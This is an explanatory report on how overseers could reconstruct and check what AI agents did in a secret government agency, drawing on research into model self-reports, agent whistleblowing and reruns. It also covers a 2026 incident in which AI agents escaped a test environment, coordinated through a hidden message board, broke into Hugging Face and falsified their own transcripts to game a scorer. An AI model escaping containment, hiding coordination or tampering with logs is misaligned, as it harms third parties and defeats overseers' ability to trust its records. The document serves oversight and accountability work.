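An AI agent normally has no memory of a finished session unless software has stored one. If the inspector general asked a fresh copy of the search agent why it had looked up the staffers' debts, the copy would have no memory of that evening and might invent an answer. The inspector general would first have to give it the log, and its reply would then be an interpretation of the log, which an outside expert could also provide. The agent's interpretation would be worth more than the expert's only if the model had access to information about its own workings that the expert lacked.

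There is some evidence that models can report on their own internal states, but their self-knowledge is patchy. In 2025 Anthropic researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into its models while they were running and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Anthropic had earlier traced how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do, rather than the calculation they had observed.

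Training can make models much more forthcoming. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave it longer tasks, along with a second goal that it was ordered to keep secret. In one task, the model had to book travel for a group while favouring an airline whose flights cost far more.

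The original model always denied having a secret goal when questioned. After the training it nearly always admitted to one, and in control runs without a secret goal it made false admissions at most 1% of the time. The researchers combined missed goals and false admissions into a single score from 0 to 1, which rose from 0 to 0.98. Depending on the task, they recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the goal. They recovered the most by starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking more open ones. The model disclosed less when they asked whether its behaviour was harmful.

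The trained model revealed what someone had told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded, which is useful for the invented case. But the secret instruction was still in the model's context when the researchers questioned it. The inspector general can read the order without asking the model if the agency's log preserves it, and a trained model has nothing to reveal if the agency has deleted both the log and the session. Questioning would help most with a very long log, where the model could identify the instruction that had guided a particular step.

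In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested for knowledge in the model itself. They used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to follow a set of invented biases and to deny doing so. One bias favoured answers that mentioned the populations of countries. Dietz and colleagues added a small set of extra weights to review the model's answer. These weights stayed off until the model had finished, so they could not affect the original work.

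With the reviewer on, the model correctly flagged 96.6% of the biased answers and cleared 95.3% of the unbiased ones. Without it, the model flagged none of the biased answers. An ordinary copy of Llama, which had never learned the biases, flagged only 46.1% of them. The difference suggests that the reviewer had access to information inside the model that an outsider could not get from the text. The researchers trained each version only once and reported results for the best of several ways of asking, so the method may do somewhat worse in practice.

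A reviewer like this might help with Rozenshtein's imagined model of a president's wishes. The reviewer might describe a tendency that the model's training had produced, even if the log contained no order.

Dietz and colleagues describe a related approach in which OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each answer and rewarded the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model had done the task. They report that the models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour. All these methods depend on someone choosing to train the model to be candid. An agency head who controlled the system could leave that training out, unless an overseer required it and checked the installed version.

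Without such training, an agent's account of its own misconduct can be very unreliable. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found that after knowingly exceeding their authority, four agents gave false reports in 5%, 7%, 46% and 71% of cases. Showing them the true log first did little to reduce false reports. The system's record, which the agents did not write, still showed what they had done. Investigators should therefore check an agent's statement against the log, and never use the statement to correct the log.

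### Whether an agent would come forward

An AI agent that noticed wrongdoing could email an inspector general without being asked, and it would risk less than an employee would. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri, 2026) found that fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40–80% of cases. Reporting damaged the person's career prospects in roughly half. An agent has no career, but its owner can retrain it or change its instructions so that it never reports anything, which an agency cannot do to an employee.

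Some models have tried to contact outsiders in tests. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 often took drastic steps, including emailing the press and law enforcement, in test scenarios where its user was committing serious wrongdoing and its instructions encouraged it to take initiative. Anthropic warned that such steps could be mistaken if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

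Agrawal and colleagues later built WhistleBench, a set of test cases for measuring how likely models are to report wrongdoing in this way. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tests count any attempt to send information outside the conversation without the user's instruction or consent. An email to a company's own compliance office and an email to a newspaper therefore both count as whistleblowing. For a secret agency, the first might be a lawful report and the second a serious crime, so an overseer would learn little from one combined reporting rate.

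It also matters whom the agent warns. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a Claude Sonnet model warned its user after noticing a planted instruction, sometimes instead of finishing its task. Such a warning helps when an outsider planted the instruction. In the invented case, the user is the agency head, so the warning would go to the only person who already knew. Agents may also help conceal wrongdoing. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a fictional chief executive ordered agents to remove evidence of fraud and violence, and their responses ranged from calling for help to complying.

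Developers currently tell their models not to report people on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. It accepts that such reporting could be right in principle, but argues that the model's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling these reports. Claude may still object or refuse to take part. OpenAI's Model Spec of late 2025 tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

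These rules would allow an agent to ask the agency head for a legal basis or decline the work, and the log could record either. The rules restrict unauthorised reporting, but an agency could authorise a reporting channel in advance. Whether to create one is mainly a question for legislators and agencies.

The main argument for such a channel is that an AI-staffed agency might have nobody else to raise the alarm. An agent would see the order as soon as the agency head typed it, and a report that night would reach the inspector general two years before the newspaper story. Even an unreliable channel might deter an agency head who could not predict which orders an agent would report.

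False reports are the strongest practical argument against using an AI reviewer to report misconduct. Suppose an agency's AI agents carry out a million tasks, of which 100 are improper. A reviewer as accurate as the one Dietz and colleagues trained would catch about 97 of them, but it would also flag about 47,000 proper tasks, so only one flag in 485 would be right. Even if the false-alarm rate fell to one in a thousand, there would still be about ten false alarms for each real case, and the inspector general's staff might soon stop reading the reports.

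A reporting channel also creates a security risk. Someone could feed an agent forged evidence to make it accuse an innocent official or start an inquiry that exposes a real operation. An enemy who took over the channel could use it to extract secrets. Slavkovik and colleagues list this danger among the reasons organisations might resist such channels, along with the expense and the loss of control over information.

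They favour machine whistleblowing under strict conditions. A report would normally go first to internal compliance, then to an independent auditor and then to a regulator, although an agent could skip the first step in an urgent case. Before treating a report as protected, the institution would check that it was coherent and that reliable evidence did not contradict it. It would seal the reporter's identity and log every attempt to look it up.

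The invented case exposes two problems with this scheme. The first is that reporting to the compliance office, the scheme's first step, is no use if that office answers to the agency head, so an order from the agency head would have to count as urgent. The second is that the proposal covers reports about the organisation that makes or runs the AI system, but treats disclosures about a user as a separate question of confidentiality, to avoid "random snitching" (the proposal's term). The agency head is a user who also runs the organisation. A law creating a reporting channel would have to specify which rule applied, or the agency's lawyers would argue that the order was a private matter between a user and a machine.

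### Running the agents again

An investigator can put an AI agent back in the same situation and change one detail, which is impossible with a person. Roth proposed something similar for machine evidence. The hint experiments also change one detail, and they revealed influences that the models' own explanations left out.

Suppose the inspector general gives the search agent the original order 100 times from the agency head's account and 100 times from a junior analyst's. If the agent asks for a legal basis 20 times in the first set and 90 times in the second, the agency head's rank made a large difference, whatever the agent wrote that evening. These numbers are invented for illustration. The method doesn't depend on the agent being honest, and each copy starts with no memory of earlier runs, so it can't rehearse its answer.

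To run such a test, an investigator needs the weights of the exact model and any changes the agency made to it. The investigator also needs everything the agent could see at the time, including standing instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and search results, as well as settings such as how much reasoning the agent could do and how much randomness went into its choice of words. The databases will have changed in two years, so their original replies must come from the log.

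OpenAI has done this on a large scale. Before releasing Astra, it took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents and had both Astra and Sol redo the last part of each. It could use only tasks for which it could recover the conversation and the files. Another model simulated the replies of outside tools. To check how realistic the results were, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and Astra's rerun side by side. The judge mistook the rerun for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

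Even if everything is preserved, the agent may not do the same thing twice. Models usually choose each word partly at random. Turning the randomness off helps, but computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the arithmetic. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives a very slightly different total from adding 0.2 and 0.3 first. The order can change with how many other requests a server is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may differ too.

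An investigator should treat reruns as a sample of the agent's behavior. If an agent takes a certain step only 5% of the time, the investigator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that step at least once. A single rerun in which the agent refuses the order would not show that a log of it obeying was false.

Customers may not control all the settings either. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, Claude 4.7 and later models reject requests to change the usual settings for randomness. Companies can also update a model without changing its name. Young found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, compared with the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. He thought his more explicit hints and broader marking were partly responsible, but could not rule out that the service was running a different version of the model.

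### When the model has been retired

Companies often retire commercial models before an inquiry would begin. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, after which requests to the model fail. Claude Opus 4.1 has the date August 5, 2025 in its official name, and Anthropic's own service offered it until August 5, 2026. The inspector general in the invented case starts work after two years. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, so researchers can no longer use its public service to repeat the original hint experiment on that model. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they offer.

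Testing a newer model is a poor substitute for testing the one the agency used. When OpenAI reran the same coding tasks on two of its models, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for the older model, Sol, but only 34 times for the newer one, Astra. If the agency's agents ran on the older model, a test of the newer one could make the order look harder to carry out than it was.

Keeping the old weights would solve part of this problem. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It said it withdraws old models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights is much cheaper and would allow the company to bring a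 model back.

The promise is voluntary and gives no investigator a right to use the weights. It doesn't mention models built only for government customers, such as the Claude Gov models Anthropic announced in 2025, or changes a customer makes to a model. US records law wouldn't help either, because an ordinary commercial model isn't a federal record. An overseer would need a contract or statute requiring the supplier to keep the exact version the agency used and run it on request, on a computer cleared for the agency's data.

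Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and keeps the transcripts. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full use of this process, for a model retired in January 2026. The interviews cover the model's development and use, and any preferences it expresses about future models. They would not help an investigator, because the model has no record of its work for a particular customer.

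### Applying laboratory results to a secret agency

These experiments are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it in a classified system. Young's models answered examination questions, Li and colleagues used four tasks, and Dietz and colleagues tested biases that other researchers had invented. An intelligence agency would have different data and instructions, and might retrain the model. OpenAI cautioned that even its reruns of real coding work were a better guide to risk from use inside the company than from use by customers, because customers give the model different work.

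Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which examined Astra for OpenAI over three days, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its real tendencies. Realistic material reduces the problem but does not remove it. In OpenAI's reruns of ordinary coding work, the figure for Astra was 9.6%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

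The best evidence about a classified system would come from testing that system. Cleared staff working for an overseer could mix improper orders in with ordinary ones and record whether the agents objected, what reasons they wrote and whether they answered questions truthfully afterwards. The staff would have to repeat the tests after every change of model, since Astra's results differed greatly from those of the model it replaced. They would also need to hide the timing from the agency head, who could otherwise have the agents behave well only during the tests.

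## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about reconstruction from logs

In July 2026, investigators had to use records to reconstruct what more than a thousand AI agents had done over several days while nobody was watching. OpenAI was running the agents to measure how well its models could attack software. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

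About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to leave messages on an internal server and used these to organise the attack.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. On July 16 it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible. Its logs showed what the agent had done on its systems but did not identify whose agent it was.

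OpenAI had the records that could answer this but didn't realise it. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced the connection on July 21.

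OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the intruder by comparing records, but they were partly lucky. A separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems set off OpenAI's alert on July 19. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role only if Hugging Face had traced the server name.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the agents. The table compares how four events came to light.

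| Event in 2026 | Date | What brought it to light | Time until OpenAI found it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start leaving messages for one another | May 12 | An internal team saw an agent doing it | About 2 weeks | By August 26, at most 106 days later |
| Agents gain administrator access to the internal server | June 26 | An investigation after the server failed | 9 days | By August 26, at most 61 days later |
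| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | The victim | 9 days from the start | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Agents attack OpenAI's own systems | July 19 | An automatic alert | Same day | By August 26, at most 38 days later |

The public heard about the break-in within five days because the victim announced it. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about one flaw on July 6, but the public could learn about the other events only when OpenAI chose to describe them.

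On June 27 an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After the server failed in early July, OpenAI replaced it and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response had not realized that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. People did read this log, unlike many surveillance logs, but they did too little in response.

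OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. The company estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour: two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), relied mainly on two records. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files. Reassembled, they came to more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which had joined the attack. The other was roughly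 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

The transcripts could change how an entry in a server log was interpreted. OpenAI's timeline puts the first message on the new board at 16:01 on July 8, while the outside investigators put it at about 23:00. The difference probably arose because the agents wrote messages as folder names. One agent's transcript shows it creating folders as a test and deciding only seven hours later to use their names to ask for help. The server recorded both the tests and the messages as new folders.

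The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data, which OpenAI provided in stages during three visits totalling six days. Even with this much written evidence, they needed human witnesses, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers partly to find out how the company had selected the transcripts.

They began with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during their first visit. To check how much was missing, they picked messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found it for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a larger test and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

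OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. This time, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced each one. They linked another six to an agent but not to a specific action.

This check could work for any overseer who has two records of the same events, as long as the agency has not chosen both. It can't reveal events missing from both records. For example, some agents also exchanged files through outside services, and the investigators could only estimate from the transcripts that these exchanges were a small share of the communication.

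The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators didn't discover until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

### How three people read it all

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records, and the investigators then read selected passages themselves.

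The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless label but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

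They also concluded that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. An overseer of an AI-staffed agency would face the same problem with far more material. The overseer could at least have a different company's model also read the logs, and give human investigators the passages on which the two models disagreed.

### Whether the agents had altered the evidence

The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had completed their tasks honestly. Some therefore developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained such false entries. In one test, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

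The false entries the investigators found were all small, obvious tests. An early search for deception had missed even these, and more skilful entries would have been harder to find. The investigators found no agent that had deleted or rewritten earlier parts of its transcript, though many had that goal.

OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But the outside investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but neither report explains this. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their agreed scope.

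A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were false from the start. A separate record of the commands that actually ran, kept where the agents could not access it, might have exposed them.

The message board was easier to tamper with. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had twice gained administrator access to the server that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but they did not have the transcripts from July 19, when the agents had the most control. They thought significant tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

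Any agent could also post under another's name, and one did so by accident. After that, some agents began adding digital signatures to their messages, and by the end of July 13 they had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock, such as the date on a web response. When they tested the method on known times, half the estimates were off by no more than about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could ruin an inquiry into the invented case, where it would matter whether the agency head stated a legal authority before or after the searches.

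### What the records showed about motive

The agents' original instructions survived, and they limited each agent to attacking its assigned target in a specified way. This is strong evidence that nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face. If a government agency's agents exceeded their orders, a tasking log could clear the agency head in the same way.

Agents took assignments from one another as well as from humans. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinating agent PHASEONE. A log of human instructions alone would not have shown these assignments.

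The agents' goal was harder to establish. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It also reported that the agents were looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's report likewise describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had also worked out how to produce the codes that counted as correct answers. They thought they still needed to convince the scorer that they had obtained the codes honestly.

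To test this explanation, the investigators had AI readers classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned learning about or reaching the scorer, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' work. The two motives often overlapped, but the readers judged the scorer to be the main one for about 60% of the agents and solutions for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

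The agents' conduct supported their written reasoning, which matters because written reasoning can misstate a model's motives. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information about the scorer that only other agents could use. That makes little sense if each agent was only trying to get the answer to its own task.

The public explanation of the motive also changed. In the blog article *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that an edit to one published account replaced a claim about answer keys with a more cautious one. He argues that dated corrections are useful because they record what each organisation knew at the time.

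In the invented case, the investigator wants to know the agency head's motive. The agents' reasoning would be weaker evidence of that, because they could have recorded only what they were told and what they inferred from it.

### No agent raised the alarm

The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered telling a human about the attack or other misconduct. They found between three and six, but none of them told a human. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, or that they had no way to reach anyone. Another agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

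Many potential witnesses make a report likely only if they decide independently. These agents were copies of two models in very similar situations, so they were much closer to two witnesses than to 1,200. A government agency that ran thousands of copies of one model could not count on their number to produce a whistleblower. However, OpenAI's agents had no reporting channel, and having one might have changed the result.

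### What remained unanswered

Nobody could rerun the main model to test the explanations because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers could not use it. Locking the model was a sensible safety measure, but rerunning it would have been the best available substitute for questioning the agents. An overseer would need a secure way to run a dangerous model after an incident.

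OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The investigators could examine events from June 26 to July 13, but not how OpenAI had responded, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents had attacked other targets for other reasons. They saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI switched to a new server and, by its own account, erased the earlier message board. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps from before the switch.

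Even within those limits, the investigators never learned why many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on July 12. They also did not establish what cheating methods, if any, the agents finally used on their tasks.

METR has called for broader investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training. It acknowledges that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

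OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators kept the right to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they reported no important removals beyond those marked in the text. They also admitted they had considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

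### If nobody outside had noticed

Hugging Face had its own logs, could publish what it found and had good reason to look for the culprit. By the time OpenAI invited outside investigators, the attack was already public and in the press. OpenAI was more open than it had to be, and it twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps in their data. But it chose what evidence to share, and the evidence was of something it had not wanted to happen.

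Outside victims of a secret agency would not normally have their own logs, and reporters would not normally know what to ask about. In the invented case, the agency head wanted the file, so the agency would be sharing evidence that it had succeeded. The legislator's staff would have no sign that anyone had searched their records, and a company that sold data to the agency would see only a customer running searches.

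That company's own record of the searches could still be useful. An overseer who obtained it directly could pick searches at random and check whether each one appears in the agency's tasking log, much as the investigators matched messages to transcripts. This would require a law that made suppliers keep such records and hand them over without telling the agency which searches the overseer had chosen.

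## Who may read and hold classified records

Secrecy rules determine which overseers can read an intelligence agency's tasking log, and they often leave that choice to the official under suspicion. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine its agents' records and gave them more transcripts when they found gaps, but an intelligence agency could lawfully refuse to show the same people anything, even if its log were complete and unaltered.

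### The double black box

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks examines the combination of state secrecy and unexplainable AI that Rozenshtein warned about. In a shorter Just Security essay of the same name, she writes that AI will make it harder to identify unlawful acts, judge whether a policy works, and decide who is at fault. She doesn't assume that officials act in bad faith. Secrecy can also make well-meaning people sloppy, and outsiders help correct for that.

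Deeks's main proposal is a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one for covert action. Congress would also get regular reports and could set up a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff. She would also enlist allies, state governments and technology companies, because they sometimes know about secret work and have something the government needs. In a March 2026 lecture, she suggested requiring the president to sign off on high-risk uses (Handrinos 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*).

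In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Faiza Patel (2025) of the Brennan Center doubts that some of this would work. She points out that a rule requiring agencies to notify Congress presumes separate actions, whereas an AI system may run in the background all day. She also asks whether legislators have the expertise to evaluate what they receive, and she expects little restraint from companies that are lobbying for more military use of AI.

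A tasking log partly addresses Patel's first objection, because each order is a separate event even if the agents run continuously. Congress could require a report whenever someone tells an agency's AI to search for information about a legislator's staff. But the executive branch would still decide who could read that report.

### Access lists and the eight leaders

A compartment is a restricted category of classified information, open only to people named on an access list. Even an official with the highest clearance can't read the material without being on the list. Members of Congress and federal judges don't need clearances, but their staff do, and all of them depend on the executive branch to show them the material. In the invented case, the agency head could try to have that evening's tasking log put in a compartment with a very short list.

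The president can also limit who in Congress learns of a covert action, a secret effort to influence events abroad. Normally both intelligence committees receive the president's written approval, called a finding. But since 1980 the law has let the president tell only the "Gang of Eight" in extraordinary circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. The eight are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee.

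The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, also requires the president to give the eight leaders written reasons for the restriction and the other committee members a general description. Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both committees or justify the restriction again. The White House must record which members received the finding and when.

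The finding is the closest thing in American law to a required field in a tasking log for the authority behind each task. It must be in writing before the action starts or, in an emergency, within 48 hours of the decision. It can't approve an action that has already happened, and it must name every agency that takes a significant part.

None of this would help the legislator's staff, because the law's definition of covert action excludes intelligence gathering and traditional counterintelligence. The agency head can avoid the need for a finding just by calling the file counterintelligence. A separate law requires agencies to keep the committees informed of their other activities. In practice, agencies sometimes brief only the four committee leaders on sensitive matters. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* contrasts this custom with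 the eight-leader procedure, which has a basis in statute.

A legislator who receives such a briefing may be able to do little with it. In July 2003 officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the intelligence committee's vice chairman, on the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he said he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms to prove later what he had said. The public learned of the programme from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

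### A complaint that took 257 days

Access lists can delay even a whistleblower complaint that follows the legal route, as a recent case shows. On May 21, 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, who then coordinated the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. The employee alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's legal office had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department.

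Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided in June that the allegations would be an "urgent concern" if true, which gave the employee a right to take them to Congress. After receiving new evidence, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The employee still had the right to tell Congress, but needed Gabbard's office to explain how to send such sensitive material securely. The inspector general's office asked for those instructions at least monthly (Bertrand, 2026, *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*).

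Some of the lawyers handling the whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard were not allowed to read it. According to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*, Gabbard's top lawyer could not see it until December 1. The White House counsel then reviewed it for a possible claim of executive privilege. Gabbard approved its release on January 30, 2026, and Christopher Fox, the new inspector general and a former aide to Gabbard, hand-delivered it to Congress on February 2. Members of the Gang of Eight and some of their staff could read it but had to return it.

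Gabbard's office denied withholding the complaint and blamed a long legal review and the government shutdown, according to the Associated Press's *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026). The shutdown lasted 43 of the 257 days. Senator Mark Warner said the eight leaders had negotiated for six months to get the complaint. Fox thought the matter wasn't urgent, and the Republican chairman of the House committee agreed that it wasn't credible. They may be right, but Congress could not judge for itself until it had the complaint.

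An AI agent could not use the complaint process. The U.S. Code gives it to "an employee of the Agency, or of a contractor to the Agency", so Congress would have to amend the law before an AI agent's report about the agency head could count as a protected complaint.

### Halting an inspector general

The CIA's director can bar the agency's inspector general from starting or finishing an investigation, or from issuing a subpoena, if the director decides this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The director must then send the reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days. The inspector general may comment to the committees but might not see all the reasons, because the director can withhold details of sources and methods.

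The Director of National Intelligence has a similar power over the inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a whole, under a statute reproduced by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) lists six other agency heads who can stop certain inquiries, including the secretary of defense and the attorney general. The secretary of homeland security can also bar the department's inspector general from seeing certain sensitive information, under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*.

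If the invented agency were the CIA, its head could use this power to stop the inquiry into the legislator's file, but Congress would find out. An inspector general who needs to investigate a Senate-confirmed official, or who has failed in every attempt to get important documents, must tell the intelligence committees immediately. The committees would then know there was something to ask about, but they would still have to get the log from the agency.

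### Shared intelligence and state secrets

Agencies also restrict records through originator control, which lets whoever produced a piece of intelligence decide who else may see it. If the agents had used a foreign service's intercepts to compile the file, the American agency could say it needed that service's permission to show them to an overseer. Governments have good reason to respect this control, because partners who don't trust them will share less. But an agency could keep a questionable file from overseers by putting a foreign report in it. In 2018, oversight bodies from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland jointly warned that services were exchanging data across borders while their overseers could not discuss it with one another.

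If the dispute reached a court, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash wanted the accident report, but the Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment. The Court let the Air Force withhold it even though no judge had read it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. A later court still refused to reopen the case, because the Air Force's original claim could be read as reasonable.

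Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter before claiming the state secrets privilege. In a lawsuit by the legislator's staff, this person could well be the agency head who ordered the file. A 2009 Justice Department policy forbids using the privilege to hide lawbreaking, and the attorney general, who also works for the president, must approve each claim.

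In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a prison in Poland, although public reports and a European court had already described it. A leaked tasking log might therefore be unavailable as evidence even if it had convinced the public.

### Removing the overseers

An overseer's right to read a log is of little use if the president can dismiss anyone who exercises it. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general on one night in January 2025, and nearly 20 in total by June 2026. His administration also froze funding for the council that coordinates their work. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken this law but didn't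 reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, because he could give notice and fire them again.

Trump also removed Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which has access to classified information about counterterrorism programmes. With one member left, the board could not open or close projects, though staff could continue approved work (The Record). In May 2025 a judge ruled the firings of Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

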